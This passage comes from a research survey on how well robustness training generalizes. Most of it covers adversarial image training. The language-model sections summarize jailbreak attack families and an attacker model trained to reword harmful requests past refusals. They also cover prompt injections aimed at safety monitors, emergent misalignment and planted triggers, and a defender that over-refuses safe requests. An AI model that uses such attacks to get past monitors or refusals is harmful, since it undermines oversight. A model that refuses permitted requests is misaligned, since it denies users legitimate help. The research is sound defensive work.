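These ratios probably overstate how well the methods generalize. One of the ten new corruptions scatters dark pixels over the image, much as impulse noise scatters bright ones, and every method did well on it. Mintun and colleagues concede that their measure may have failed for this corruption. When this corruption and a checkerboard pattern are left out, Patch Gaussian's error was 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training, while AugMix's was still lower at 54.3%.

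### Training against the worst change in a set

The corruptions above are random. An attacker instead looks for the change that does the most damage to a particular network, and adversarial training prepares the network for that search. Let x be an image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, L the loss (how wrong the answer is) and S the set of changes the attacker may make. The goal is

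min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ; x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over the training data. The inner part finds the worst change to each image. In practice, an algorithm takes several small steps that raise the loss, and after each step it moves the result back into S if necessary. The outer part then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images. Researchers have used many different sets, each with a limit ε on the size of the change.

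| Set | What the attacker may do |
|---|---|
| L∞ | Change every pixel value by at most ε |
| L2 | Change the image so that the square root of the summed squared changes is at most ε |
| L1 | Change the image so that the absolute changes add up to at most ε |
| Elastic | Warp the image by moving pixels along a smoothed field of shifts, each at most ε before smoothing |
| JPEG | Change each frequency component that JPEG compression uses by at most ε |

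The formula trains the network only against changes in S. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested whether a network trained this way also withstands other changes, using all five sets, in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*. They trained networks on photographs from 100 classes, using each set at several strengths, and tested every network against 32 attacks. They varied the strength because a weak attack does little damage to any trained network, which can make protection look more general than it is.

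Elastic training gave the worst results. When ε was 4 or more, it raised accuracy against strong warping but lowered accuracy against every other type of attack. Testing at a single strength could have missed this negative transfer. L2 training transferred better than L∞ training, which was then the usual choice. It gave slightly lower accuracy against L∞ attacks but higher accuracy against all other types.

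### A benchmark for unforeseen attacks

Several of the same researchers turned this approach into a benchmark, ImageNet-UA, in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019). Developers may train against L∞ and L2 attacks but not against the attacks in the test. An early version held out six attacks: L1, elastic, JPEG, simulated fog, simulated snow and a striped texture called Gabor noise. The score for an attack is

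100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at six strengths) / (sum of the best accuracies that adversarial training reached at those strengths).

A score of 100 therefore means the network does as well as if it had trained against that attack. In the transfer ratios below, the harm is the shortfall from 100.

| Training | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Score, trained attack | Average score, six held-out attacks | Transfer ratio |
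|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 (L∞), 17.2 (L2) | 14.0 | – |
| L∞, ε = 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 | 0.47 |
| L∞, ε = 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 | 0.40 |
| L∞, ε = 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 | 0.31 |
| L∞, ε = 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 | 0.24 |
| L2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8 | 88.5 | 50.7 | 0.50 |

Training against stronger L∞ attacks raised the score on L∞ attacks from 72.1 to almost 90, but the score on the held-out attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. A developer who tested only with L∞ attacks would have chosen one of the networks least protected against other attacks. Training against L2 attacks did better, with a held-out score of 50.7, but lowered accuracy on clean images by ten points. Training against both L∞ and L2 attacks took twice the computing power and had a held-out score of 50.9. AugMix, which uses no attacks, raised the held-out score of a similar network from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved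 its accuracy on clean images.

*Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* describes the latest version of the benchmark, which has nineteen attacks outside the L1, L2 and L∞ family, eighteen of them new. The benchmark summarizes a network's results as its Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy. The abstract reports that many different techniques improve robustness to unforeseen attacks, a more positive conclusion than the early version's. Having more attacks makes it harder for a method to do well just because its training resembles one or two of them. However, the benchmark still tests categories of attack that were held out from training rather than ones nobody anticipated.

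### When protection against one attack rules out protection against another

When training against one attack makes a model more vulnerable to another, the cause may be the data rather than the training method. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that no classifier can withstand two types of attack at once on some data with one strong feature and many weak ones.

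Suppose the strong feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs 95% of the time. Each of 10,000 weak features averages +0.02 for cats and −0.02 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the sign of the sum of all 10,000 gives the right answer 97.7% of the time.

An L∞ attacker with ε = 0.04 can hardly affect the strong feature, but can lower all of a cat's weak features by 0.04, which moves their average from +0.02 to −0.02, the average for dogs. An L1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can't noticeably change the average of 10,000 weak features, but can switch a dog's strong feature from −1 to +1. Both attacked animals now have a cat's strong feature and a dog's weak ones. They look the same, so any answer the classifier gives is wrong for one of them. Averaged over the two attacks, its error rate is at least 50%, which is no better than giving the same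 answer every time.

Tramèr and Boneh chose such simple data for the sake of the proof. People can recognize a cat after either kind of change to a photograph, so real images must contain features that survive both. The conflict was milder in their experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs. Networks trained against several types of attack usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than networks trained and tested on one type.

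A network trained against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks on handwritten digits did much worse. It seemed to resist all three, but attacks that don't use the network's gradients reduced its accuracy to 52%. The training had partly taught it to give misleading gradients, so gradient-based attacks missed changes that would have fooled it. Tramèr and Boneh also show that an attacker who combines a little L∞ noise with a small rotation can do more damage than one who can use only one of them. Protecting against each known category separately therefore doesn't protect against mixtures of them. *Lost in the Noise* found something similar with mixtures of irrelevant text.

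### Why one study found that elastic training helps

Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020) seem to contradict Kang and colleagues in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*. They trained networks on one of six everyday distortions and tested them on the other five and on adversarial images. In the earlier study, elastic training had made networks more vulnerable to every other attack. Here, on four of the five datasets, it helped against everything tested except Gaussian noise. On the fifth, it also made wave-shaped distortions more harmful. L∞ adversarial training made the everyday distortions more harmful, sometimes doubling the loss of accuracy.

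The two studies used the same name for different kinds of training. Kang and colleagues searched for the warp that would do the most damage to each image and trained only on the attacked images. Gulshad and colleagues warped images at random and mixed them with clean ones. They also set every distortion to a strength that lowered the original network's accuracy by 10 points. Kang and colleagues, by contrast, saw the damage to other kinds of robustness when they trained against strong warping. Mild random warping resembles a change of viewpoint, so it gives a network more examples of what a bird or a car can look like. Training against the worst strong warp may instead lead the network to rely on features that survive warping but few other changes, as in Tramèr and Boneh's example.

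The tests differed too. Kang and colleagues generated new attacks against each trained network, while most of Gulshad and colleagues' test distortions were random and mild. Some of the improvement may also have been a general gain in accuracy, because on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, training on any of the six distortions also raised accuracy on clean images.

Surprisingly, training on random distortions recovered all the accuracy lost to adversarial images on two datasets. This would be easier to explain if the researchers had designed those images to fool the original network, because a change chosen for one network often has little effect on another. Together, the two studies suggest that training on mild elastic distortions helps with everyday variation, but they don't show that it protects against an attacker looking for a weakness.

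### Training against everything people can't see

If transfer between small sets is unreliable, developers can try a much larger set. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, aimed to include every change that people would not notice. No formula describes human perception exactly, so they used a neural network to approximate it. Let φ(x) be the network's activations for an image, rescaled so that no layer dominates. The distance between two images is

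d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖,

and the attacker may make any change that keeps this distance below a limit. In a study with online workers, this distance agreed well with how noticeable people found seven types of attack.

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested networks on photographs with five kinds of attack: L∞, L2, JPEG, small spatial shifts and recoloring. An image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five. Accuracy by this measure was 0.5% after L∞ training, 12.3% after L2 training and 32.5% after perceptual training. Perceptual training did not specifically target any of the five attacks.

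But it had trained against many of the same changes, because the perceptual set contains a large part of each of the sets in the test, as Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) point out in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*. The result is better evidence for wide coverage than for transfer to something new. It is still useful, because a single description covers attacks that developers would otherwise have to list one by one. However, a plainly visible change, such as a sticker on a stop sign or a watermark across a photograph, can lie outside the set even though it doesn't change the right answer. Even within the set, a stronger perceptual attack reduced the most robust network in the study to 2.4% accuracy.

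### Keeping the network's features steady

Dai and colleagues asked what a developer can guarantee about attacks that are not in the training set. Let S be the set of changes used in training, and let T be a larger set that contains S and that the attacker will actually use. Split the network into a part h that computes features from the image and a classifier that turns the features into an answer. The variation of h over a set N is

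V(h, N) = E[ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ],

where N(x) contains all the altered versions of x that the set allows. It measures how far apart an attacker can push the features of a single image. Their bound is

(loss under T) − (loss under S) ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T),

where ρ and σ limit how quickly the loss and the classifier's output can change. The reasoning is short. The worst image in T and the worst image in S both belong to T, so their features differ by at most the variation over T. If the features are close, the losses must be close too.

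A developer who doesn't know T can't calculate V(h, T), so Dai and colleagues assume that there is an increasing function s, with s(0) = 0, such that V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every network under consideration. Reducing the variation over the known set S then also lowers the upper bound on the variation over the unknown set T. Their method, variation regularization, adds λ · V(h, S) to the adversarial training loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method resembles the activation matching used against misleading cues, except that it compares two altered inputs with each other.

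The guarantee depends on whether s exists. Dai and colleagues prove that it does for linear feature extractors when all the changes are bounded by norms such as L2 and L∞, provided the extractor doesn't respond far more strongly in some directions than in others. They also show that the guarantee can fail if S contains only the unaltered image, because V(h, S) is then zero for every network and the developer learns nothing about T. They have no proof for neural networks, but they tested 315 saved versions of trained networks for each type of training attack and found that variation over the larger set stayed below a linear function of variation over the smaller one. These tests covered only L2 and L∞ attacks. A network whose features hold steady under small pixel changes could still react strongly to a sticker, in which case the bound would not be useful. Dai and colleagues also acknowledge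 that the bound can be loose even where it applies.

In practice, the method improved protection against other attacks. The table shows accuracy for one type of network on CIFAR-10. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network withstood the trained attack, stronger L∞ and L2 attacks, spatial shifts and recoloring.

| Training attack | Variation penalty | Clean (%) | Trained attack (%) | Trained attack and spatial shifts (%) | All attacks (%) |
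|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | No | 88.5 | 66.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| L2 | Yes | 85.2 | 67.4 | 34.4 | 11.8 |
| L∞ | No | 82.8 | 47.5 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| L∞ | Yes | 72.9 | 48.8 | 18.6 | 12.6 |

Accuracy on the trained attack hardly changed, so a test with that attack alone would have missed almost the whole benefit. The improvement against spatial shifts is good evidence of transfer, because neither L2 nor L∞ training includes them. The penalty lowered accuracy on clean images by between 3 and 10 points, and the model still misclassified about seven images in eight under at least one attack. Combining the penalty with perceptual training at its usual strength raised accuracy against four attacks together only from 27.8% to 28.8%, but raised it from 9.8% to 30.8% against the strongest perceptual attack.

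*Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) reuses the images and about 83,000 human responses from the 2018 distortion experiments, along with networks trained on one distortion and tested on all of them, to compare the mistakes that people and networks make. Results from the vision-language models described earlier show that resistance to ordinary corruption need not extend to meaningful but irrelevant content, so passing a test with blur and noise is weak evidence that a model will ignore an unrelated object in the picture.

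### Attacks on a language model's internal state

The formula for adversarial training is harder to apply to text because a word can't change by a tiny amount. Latent adversarial training instead changes the model's activations. If h is the first part of the model and g the rest, the inner step looks for the worst small change δ to h(x), and training then makes g(h(x) + δ) give the right output. Developers need only a limit on how far an input that causes a failure might move the activations, not the input itself.

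In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested image classifiers and language models on kinds of attack left out of training and on hidden triggers planted in the training data. Latent training usually protected better against the new attacks than ordinary adversarial training did, and usually gave better results on clean data. Like perceptual training, it uses a broad set instead of a list of inputs, in this case a set of changes to the model's activations. That set may contain the effects of inputs nobody has listed, but the training can't help with an input whose effect on the activations lies outside it.

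### The same training with a different source of attacks

*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used the same procedure to train Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with ordinary safety training, to defend against attacks from either a broad or a narrow source. The broad source was a second language model, trained by reinforcement learning to reword harmful requests without seeing any examples of known attacks. Its reward was the product of two scores, one for getting past the defender's refusal and one for how well the answer served the original request, so turning a harmful request into a harmless one earned no reward. The narrow source was a collection of attacks from one known family, which refines a prompt over repeated attempts.

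Reinforcement learning first rewarded both defenders for refusing the attacks. Fine-tuning then trained them on good refusals mixed with helpful answers to ordinary requests. The test used 200 harmful requests and five families of known attack. The harm score is 0 if the model refuses, and otherwise rises toward 1 as the answer becomes more convincing and specific. The table averages the scores over two sets of requests.

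| Attack family, by kind | Before training | Narrow source | Broad source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative refinement (the narrow source) | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Tree search | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Evolutionary search | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Persuasion | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

Markasserithodi and colleagues report that the average harm score fell by 43.2% for the defender trained on the broad source and 28.6% for the one trained on the narrow source. These averages understate the difference because they include the family that the narrow defender trained on. On the four families that neither defender trained on, harm fell by 51% for the broad defender and 9% for the narrow one. The narrow defender removed 79% of the harm from its own family, so its transfer ratio is about 0.11.

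The broad defender had not seen the attack families before, but it may have seen some of the harmful requests. One description of the attacker's training data includes requests from JailbreakBench, which supplied half of the test, while another mentions only BeaverTails, which supplied the other half. The result also holds on the BeaverTails half alone, where harm from the four unseen families fell by 47% with the broad source and by 8% with the narrow source.

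Markasserithodi and colleagues think that the attacker discovered basic ways of framing a request that many families of attack share, and that the defender learned to recognize them. The defender's mistakes support this explanation. It answered 44% of the 250 requests in XSTest that are safe but look unsafe. Among these, it answered 96% of questions about public figures and 76% of requests for definitions, but only 8% of requests set in games or fiction. It seems to have learned to distrust fictional framing, which is common in attacks but also in ordinary creative writing. In the terms used earlier, this is closer to a list with broad entries than to judging what a request is for.

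The paper also reports that the defender wrongly refused none of 100 ordinary requests. The requests came from the same collection as the helpful examples in the fine-tuning data, so they were new instances of a familiar category. The defender did badly on the safe requests in XSTest, which are a harder test.

Training also lowered the defender's score on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation, from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10, with the largest losses in subjects that need reasoning. Some of the fall in harm may therefore reflect a less capable model, since less convincing and less specific answers count as less harmful. Refusing too much would also lower the harm score. The paper reports these side effects only for the broad defender, so it's unclear how much of its advantage over the narrow one came from recognizing attacks better and how much from being more cautious.

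This protection did not extend to translated requests. On JailbreakBench, the broad defender's harm score for them rose from 0.040 to 0.115 after training. The model answered 23% of them, up from 8%, and those answers scored about 0.5 on average, the same as before training. Markasserithodi and colleagues call the increase in the harm score minor and say that answers at this level contain little of practical use, but the average is low mainly because the model still refused most of the requests. The narrow defender's score rose by a similar amount, to 0.124, so the cause was probably the shared training procedure and not the choice of attacks.

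Repeating the cycle, with the attacker learning to beat the improved defender, raised the reduction in harm from 43.2% to 66.1% after two rounds and 76.0% after three. Iterative refinement remained the most harmful family of attacks, and the score for translated requests on JailbreakBench stayed above 0.10. The paper doesn't report how the extra rounds affected general ability or refusals of safe requests. All these results come from one model with 8 billion parameters, and other language models judged the answers.

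## What decides whether the training generalizes?

Training data alone can't determine which features a model should ignore. Whether robustness training generalizes therefore depends on other things, such as how many categories the training covers, what the model has already learned and exactly what the training rewards. Of the conditions researchers have proposed, variety in the training categories has the best experimental support, but all of them have counterexamples.

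### Why data alone can't identify a shortcut

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) uses images of handwritten digits colored red or green to demonstrate the problem. The label is 0 or 1, and the digit's shape and color each predict it imperfectly. In one version of the data, shape is the stable feature. It agrees with the label in 75% of images from every source, while color agrees in 80% of images from one source and 90% from the other. In the second version, color is stable at 85%, while shape agrees in 80% of images from one source and 70% from the other. When the two sources are mixed in equal parts, the versions become identical, with shape agreeing in 75% of images and color in 85%.

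| Shape | Color | Share of the mixed data |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with label | Agrees with label | 63.75% |
| Agrees | Disagrees | 11.25% |
| Disagrees | Agrees | 21.25% |
| Disagrees | Disagrees | 3.75% |

A model should ignore color in the first version and shape in the second, but no algorithm that sees only the mixed data can get both right. Lin and colleagues prove that any such mixed dataset could also have come from a process with different stable features.

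EIIL infers shortcuts from a partly trained model. On test images where the unstable feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time, it scored 67.2% when shape was the stable feature and 17.8% when color was. Standard training showed the opposite pattern, scoring 14.5% and 80.1%. A method given the source of each training image did well in both cases (66.4% and 84.7%). So a method can appear to discover shortcuts when its built-in biases merely suit the benchmark.

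Robustness training supplies some of the missing information. When a developer adds Liz's peaches to a problem and leaves the answer unchanged, the example shows that the peaches are irrelevant. It doesn't show whether the lighthouse page is relevant, so how the model treats that page depends on its existing tendencies.

### How many environments are enough?

The method that knew the sources was invariant risk minimization, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, introduced. They call each set of conditions under which data is collected an environment. Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture, compared with 90% in another. The link between cows and grass varies, which suggests that a classifier shouldn't rely on it. The method looks for a representation Φ of the input for which a single classifier w is the best one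 in every environment:

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), where w must also minimize Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) in each environment e separately.

Here Rₑ is the error in environment e. In one of their examples, X₁ has variance σ², the target Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. The best prediction of Y from both variables gives X₁ the weight 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ the weight σ²/(σ² + 1). These weights are 0.09 and 0.91 in an environment where σ² is 10, and 0.05 and 0.95 in one where σ² is 20. Because the weights change, the method rejects this predictor. The best weight for X₁ alone is always 1, so the method keeps the predictor that uses only X₁, although it is less accurate in both environments.

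Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, show that in one model of the data, the best solution ignores every shortcut feature if and only if there are more training environments than shortcut features. In this model, core and shortcut features are normally distributed around averages that change sign with the class. The core averages are the same in every environment, while the shortcut averages differ. The result also assumes unlimited data from each environment, known environment labels, inputs that mix the features linearly, and averages that don't line up by coincidence.

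An example with two shortcuts shows why. Suppose a background and a watermark each have a standard deviation of 1. For one class, the background averages 2 and the watermark averages 1 in the first environment, and these averages swap in the second. Neither feature is stable, but their sum averages 3 in both environments. The sum has a variance of 2, so its best weight is 2 × 3/2 = 3 in both environments. It therefore passes the test, and because it also reduces the training error, the method uses it. In a new environment where the averages are −2 and −1, the sum points to the wrong class.

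If we add a third training environment with averages of 2 and −1, the sum averages 1 there, so its best weight is no longer 3 and the method rejects it. To pass, any other combination, a × background + b × watermark, would need 2a + b = a + 2b = 2a − b, which holds only if a and b are both zero.

This guarantee disappears when the model can be nonlinear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the shortcuts near the training environments and uses them everywhere else, which is a mathematical version of list matching. In high dimensions, it differs from the ideal predictor on only a tiny share of the training data. In a sufficiently different environment, it behaves almost exactly like a model with standard training, and if the shortcuts reverse strongly enough, it is nearly always wrong. The proof shows that such a predictor exists, but it doesn't show that training a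 neural network would find it. Still, counting environments can't provide a guarantee for language models, even if someone could count the ways text can be irrelevant.

### Variety in the training categories

Each additional category can still rule out some wrong rules that fit the others. Robotics researchers have long used this idea, which they call domain randomization. The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* cites *CAD2RL* (2016), which trained a flight controller without any real images. Varying the simulated walls, lighting and furniture greatly improved the controller's real-world performance.

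The essay distinguishes this variation in irrelevant details from variation in the feature that matters. For example, a network trained on forks with three to five tines may fail on one with six, however many table patterns and camera angles the training included. Similarly, a thousand distractor sentences about other people's fruit vary only in their details, so varying the category requires adding other kinds of text, such as chat logs and lighthouse pages.

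Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, ran the most direct test of how the number of training categories affects generalization, although their categories are reasoning tasks rather than distractors. They wrote 400 programs that each generate and check one type of problem, such as sorting a list, solving a Sudoku or finding an integral. They trained four language models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 types and tested them on 2,500 problems from 50 other types. For every model, accuracy on those 50 types rose with the number of training types. A single program can generate unlimited problems, so a larger supply of data doesn't explain the gain.

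The experiment used only one collection of each size, and each contained all the smaller ones, so the results can't fully separate the effect of the number of types from the effect of which types were chosen. The held-out types were also a random sample of the same 400, so they resemble the training types more than an unanticipated failure would.

Covering the right difficulty levels was not enough, either. Zeng and colleagues trained one model on problems that got harder as it improved, and another on a fixed range of difficulty that included every level the first one reached. The second model did worse because fewer of its problems were at a level it could learn from. This is also an argument for adversarial training, which adapts its attacks to the current model.

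The evidence on distractors and attacks is thinner but points the same way. Chua and colleagues got about three times as much transfer from varied paraphrases as from a single wording, and in *CHASE*, training on a broad source of attacks protected much better against new attack families than training on a narrow one. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) trained detectors of faked images on two attacks and tested them on a third. It reports that training on more varied attacks generally helped against unseen ones, except with one attack in some settings.

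Training on a single category can make a model worse at others. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), reinforcement learning in one environment raised scores in other environments by an average of 3.3 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 3.4 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. But training the larger model on BabyAI, a set of navigation tasks in a simple grid world, cut its score on a simulated shopping site from 28.59 to 10.25.

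*Vero* (2026) found similar side effects in visual reasoning. Training only on captioning and instruction-following lowered one model's scores in the other five categories by 2.1 to 7.7 points. Training on the same total number of examples, drawn from all six categories, improved scores in every category. This supports training on a mixture, but it isn't evidence of transfer, because the mixture contained all the tested categories.

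Variety doesn't always help. The image networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained on eight conditions still failed on a ninth. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), training on a mixture of short tasks transferred only weakly to unseen long ones, and synthetic tasks designed to teach a specific behavior were more useful. In *CrossEnv* (2026), by contrast, training on shorter workflows helped models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on longer ones, though a model with 1.7 billion got worse on long tasks late in training. All three models improved on new combinations of familiar environments, which is easier than generalizing to an unfamiliar environment.

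### Closeness inside the model

Training against one category of distractor could also protect against others if the model handles them with shared components, so it would be useful to predict before training how far a change will spread. The most detailed attempt at such a prediction is for emergent misalignment, in which narrow harmful training leads to bad behavior in other areas.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned six open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations. They ran each original model on the training prompts and on 822 user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, and recorded its activations. The distance from a prompt q to the training data is

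1 − cos(h(q), c),

where h(q) is the activation at the end of the prompt in one of the model's middle layers, and c is the average activation over the training prompts. After the fine-tuning, GPT-5.4 rated the harmfulness of each response from 0 to 100.

Prompts closer to the training data produced more harmful responses. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 in the fine-tuned models, compared with only −0.07 in the original models. The distance was measurable before fine-tuning, so it predicted where the harmful responses would appear.

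The correlation is probably weaker than −0.73 for individual prompts, because Li and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts with similar distances. They also reported the layer with the strongest correlation, although many other layers gave similar results. For the three advice datasets, open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training data, so open-endedness may account for some of the effect. It doesn't explain the effect for insecure code, where distance and open-endedness weren't strongly linked.

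The form of the training data mattered as well as its content. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the substance the same. The test questions were phrased more like requests for advice, and the code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average.

Their results are also evidence against a single mechanism behind all such behavior. They compared the directions in activation space that separate misaligned from normal responses. In the Olmo model, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar (a cosine of 0.77), but the directions from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). The medical model gave misaligned responses 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced that rate to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. A fix based on one case of a failure can therefore make another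 case worse, even when the behavior looks the same.

Li and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning doesn't simply give the model an evil persona. When they told four models to act evil, the average correlation between harmfulness and distance was only −0.08, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning. But the results varied widely between models, and Olmo's correlation was almost the same with the evil prompt (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65).

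Distance did not predict the effect of small changes to a prompt. Li and colleagues appended random tokens to eight questions, in 200 versions, and averaged 30 responses to each. The tokens changed the harmfulness ratings a great deal, but the correlation with distance was between −0.06 and −0.12 in three models. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's ratings on other prompts did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75 for the added tokens and 0.33 to 0.42 for paraphrases. However, fitting it requires the fine-tuned model's responses, so it can't forecast the result of training.

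Nobody has shown that the same measure predicts how far robustness training generalizes, though Mintun and colleagues found a similar pattern for image corruptions. Even if it does, developers need an example of a distractor to calculate its distance. They could use the measure to choose held-out categories that are far from the training data, but not to find a distractor that nobody has imagined.

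### When the same response is right

Similar inputs sometimes need different responses. Gautam and colleagues suggested that training transfers between failures that need the same correction, but their figures were inconsistent. A study of monitors, which are models that flag dangerous activity, provides better evidence.

Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained Qwen3 models to read a conversation and answer with a single token, 1 or 0. In one experiment, they trained on the question of whether a user was seeking help with a cyberattack, then tested on whether an AI agent had done something dangerous that nobody requested during a coding task. Training on the cyberattack question improved test performance 75% as much as training on agent transcripts did. The inputs were different, but both tasks required flagging harmful activity.

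Adding cyberattack data helped even when it outnumbered the agent transcripts by 14 to 1. Martin and Roger also trained the monitor on conversations in which the user's message contained a prompt injection aimed at it. This made the monitor more resistant to similar injections in an AI agent's message, although the size of the effect depended on the learning rate. These injections were in a different position and a different type of text from those in training, a change that had caused the reading models trained on SQuAD to fail.

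The same training made the model less accurate when the inputs were familiar but the question was new. When asked "Is the user French?" about conversations like those in the training data, the model kept answering yes for the harmful ones, although it had answered correctly before training. Martin and Roger call this "sticking". It suggests that the model had partly learned to answer one question about a certain type of text, regardless of the question in the prompt.

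Training against one distractor doesn't always protect against another that needs the same correction. Uniform and salt-and-pepper noise require the same correction from an image network, yet training on one gave no protection against the other. Training can also help for reasons other than a shared correction. Training on the sentiment of movie reviews made a monitor surprisingly good at spotting an AI that was secretly working on a second problem. Martin and Roger attribute this partly to the original model's very poor calibration on that test.

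### Rewarding reasons instead of answers

Training on reasons might generalize better because several rules can give the same answer. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) illustrates this with examples placed in a prompt. "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris" fits both capitals and largest cities, so the right continuation for the USA is unclear. "Australia → Sydney, Turkey → Istanbul" fits only largest cities. An explicit reason could also show which rule is meant, without a carefully chosen example.

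Their theory also covers examples that include intermediate steps. It bounds the error by a sum with one term for each step. A term is larger when the model makes more errors on familiar versions of that step, and when the examples identify the step less stably. Written reasoning therefore helps when it divides a problem into steps that the model knows and the examples make clear. The theory is about learning from a prompt without changing the model's weights, so it supports the idea behind training on reasons but doesn't test it.

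*Lost in the Noise* rewarded part of the reasoning and got good results, but it tested only familiar categories of distractor. For alignment, Anthropic has also trained Claude models on reasons for good behavior.

Supervising the reasoning isn't always necessary. Martin and Roger trained monitors only on single-token labels, with no reasoning, yet the monitors also improved when they reasoned before answering. One model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, rose from 0.84 to 0.94. This was about as good as reinforcement learning on the reasoning itself, although they hadn't tuned that method much. Using both methods in sequence worked best. In gpt-oss-20b, which always reasons, the benefit was small and inconsistent.

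Supervising written explanations may not be enough, either. GPT-3.5's arguments for cued answers were already plausible but almost always left out the cue, so a reward for plausible reasons would not have corrected them.

### A good default to extend

Robustness training is easier when the model already behaves correctly without the distractor, because it only has to extend that behavior to more inputs, not learn the task. Irpan and colleagues include this condition in their definition of consistency training, which requires the model being trained to generate its own target responses. Last-layer retraining likewise worked well only for image classifiers that already represented the animals in the images well.

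Consistency training made most of Africa and Mani's sycophantic models more sycophantic, which is the clearest counterexample to relying on a model's default. A good default also doesn't determine how widely the protection generalizes. Chua and colleagues' model had the same default for every cue but became much more resistant to some cues than to others.

### When a model ignores too much

Training can also generalize too far, so that a model ignores information it needs. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) show in *Trapped by simplicity* how noisy training data can cause this. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on strings of bits whose labels depended on only a few of the bits. Each bit in the training inputs had a fixed chance of being flipped, but the labels still matched the original strings. The researchers then tested whether the models could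 label clean strings.

A label might be 1 when three particular bits are all 1, and 0 otherwise. If each bit in the training strings has a 25% chance of being flipped, a string that shows 1s in all three positions had them there originally with a probability of only 0.75³ = 0.42. The best guess is therefore 0 for that string, as it is for every other string. A model that always answers 0 is the best possible predictor on the noisy data and still gets 87.5% of clean strings right, but it ignores the three bits that determine the label.

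Peters and colleagues measure how strongly a function f responds to its input by its sensitivity,

I(f) = Σᵢ Pr[f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped)].

In the example, the true function has a sensitivity of 0.75 and the constant answer has a sensitivity of 0. Across 3,200 randomly generated functions of five to eight relevant bits, the best predictor for noisy data was never more sensitive than the true function. Transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy data but generally failed to learn the true function. The exceptions were functions for which the best rule is the same with and without noise, such as whether the number of 1s is odd. A test with the same noise as in training would not have revealed the failures.

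In another experiment, the true function and a much simpler one were about equally accurate on noisy data, and transformers learned the simpler one. When the researchers added a term to the training loss that rewarded high sensitivity, the transformers could learn the true function, but only if the term's strength was well chosen. The abstract describes this term as a penalty on high sensitivity, but the formula rewards it. When the simpler function was much more accurate on noisy data, the transformers typically failed to learn the true function even with the reward.

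The noise in these experiments destroys relevant information, while a distractor such as Liz's peaches leaves the problem intact. The result therefore applies more directly to heavy image corruption, or to edits that damage the object a classifier should recognize. It also depends on the noise rate being fairly high and on bits flipping independently.

Language models that ignore too much often refuse requests unnecessarily, as the *CHASE* defender did, or disregard correct hints, as in Gupta and colleagues' experiments. Martin and Roger describe a related problem in their monitors, which they call overflowing. After being trained to flag only cyberattacks, a monitor also began to flag requests about chemical weapons and misinformation, although the prompt still limited it to cyberattacks.

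General tests can miss such problems. Training on the cyberattack question barely changed Qwen3-8B's scores on a test of instruction-following (0.854 before, 0.856 after) and on MMLU-Pro (0.595 before, 0.596 after). The failures appeared on inputs that resembled the training data but called for a different answer.

Further training on ordinary instructions largely fixed both sticking and overflowing, though it slightly reduced accuracy on the original task. The order of training mattered when the instructions far outnumbered the labels. In one experiment, Martin and Roger had 3,000 single-token labels and about 800 million tokens of instruction data. When they mixed the two, the labels had little effect, but training on the labels first and the instructions afterward preserved most of the benefit.

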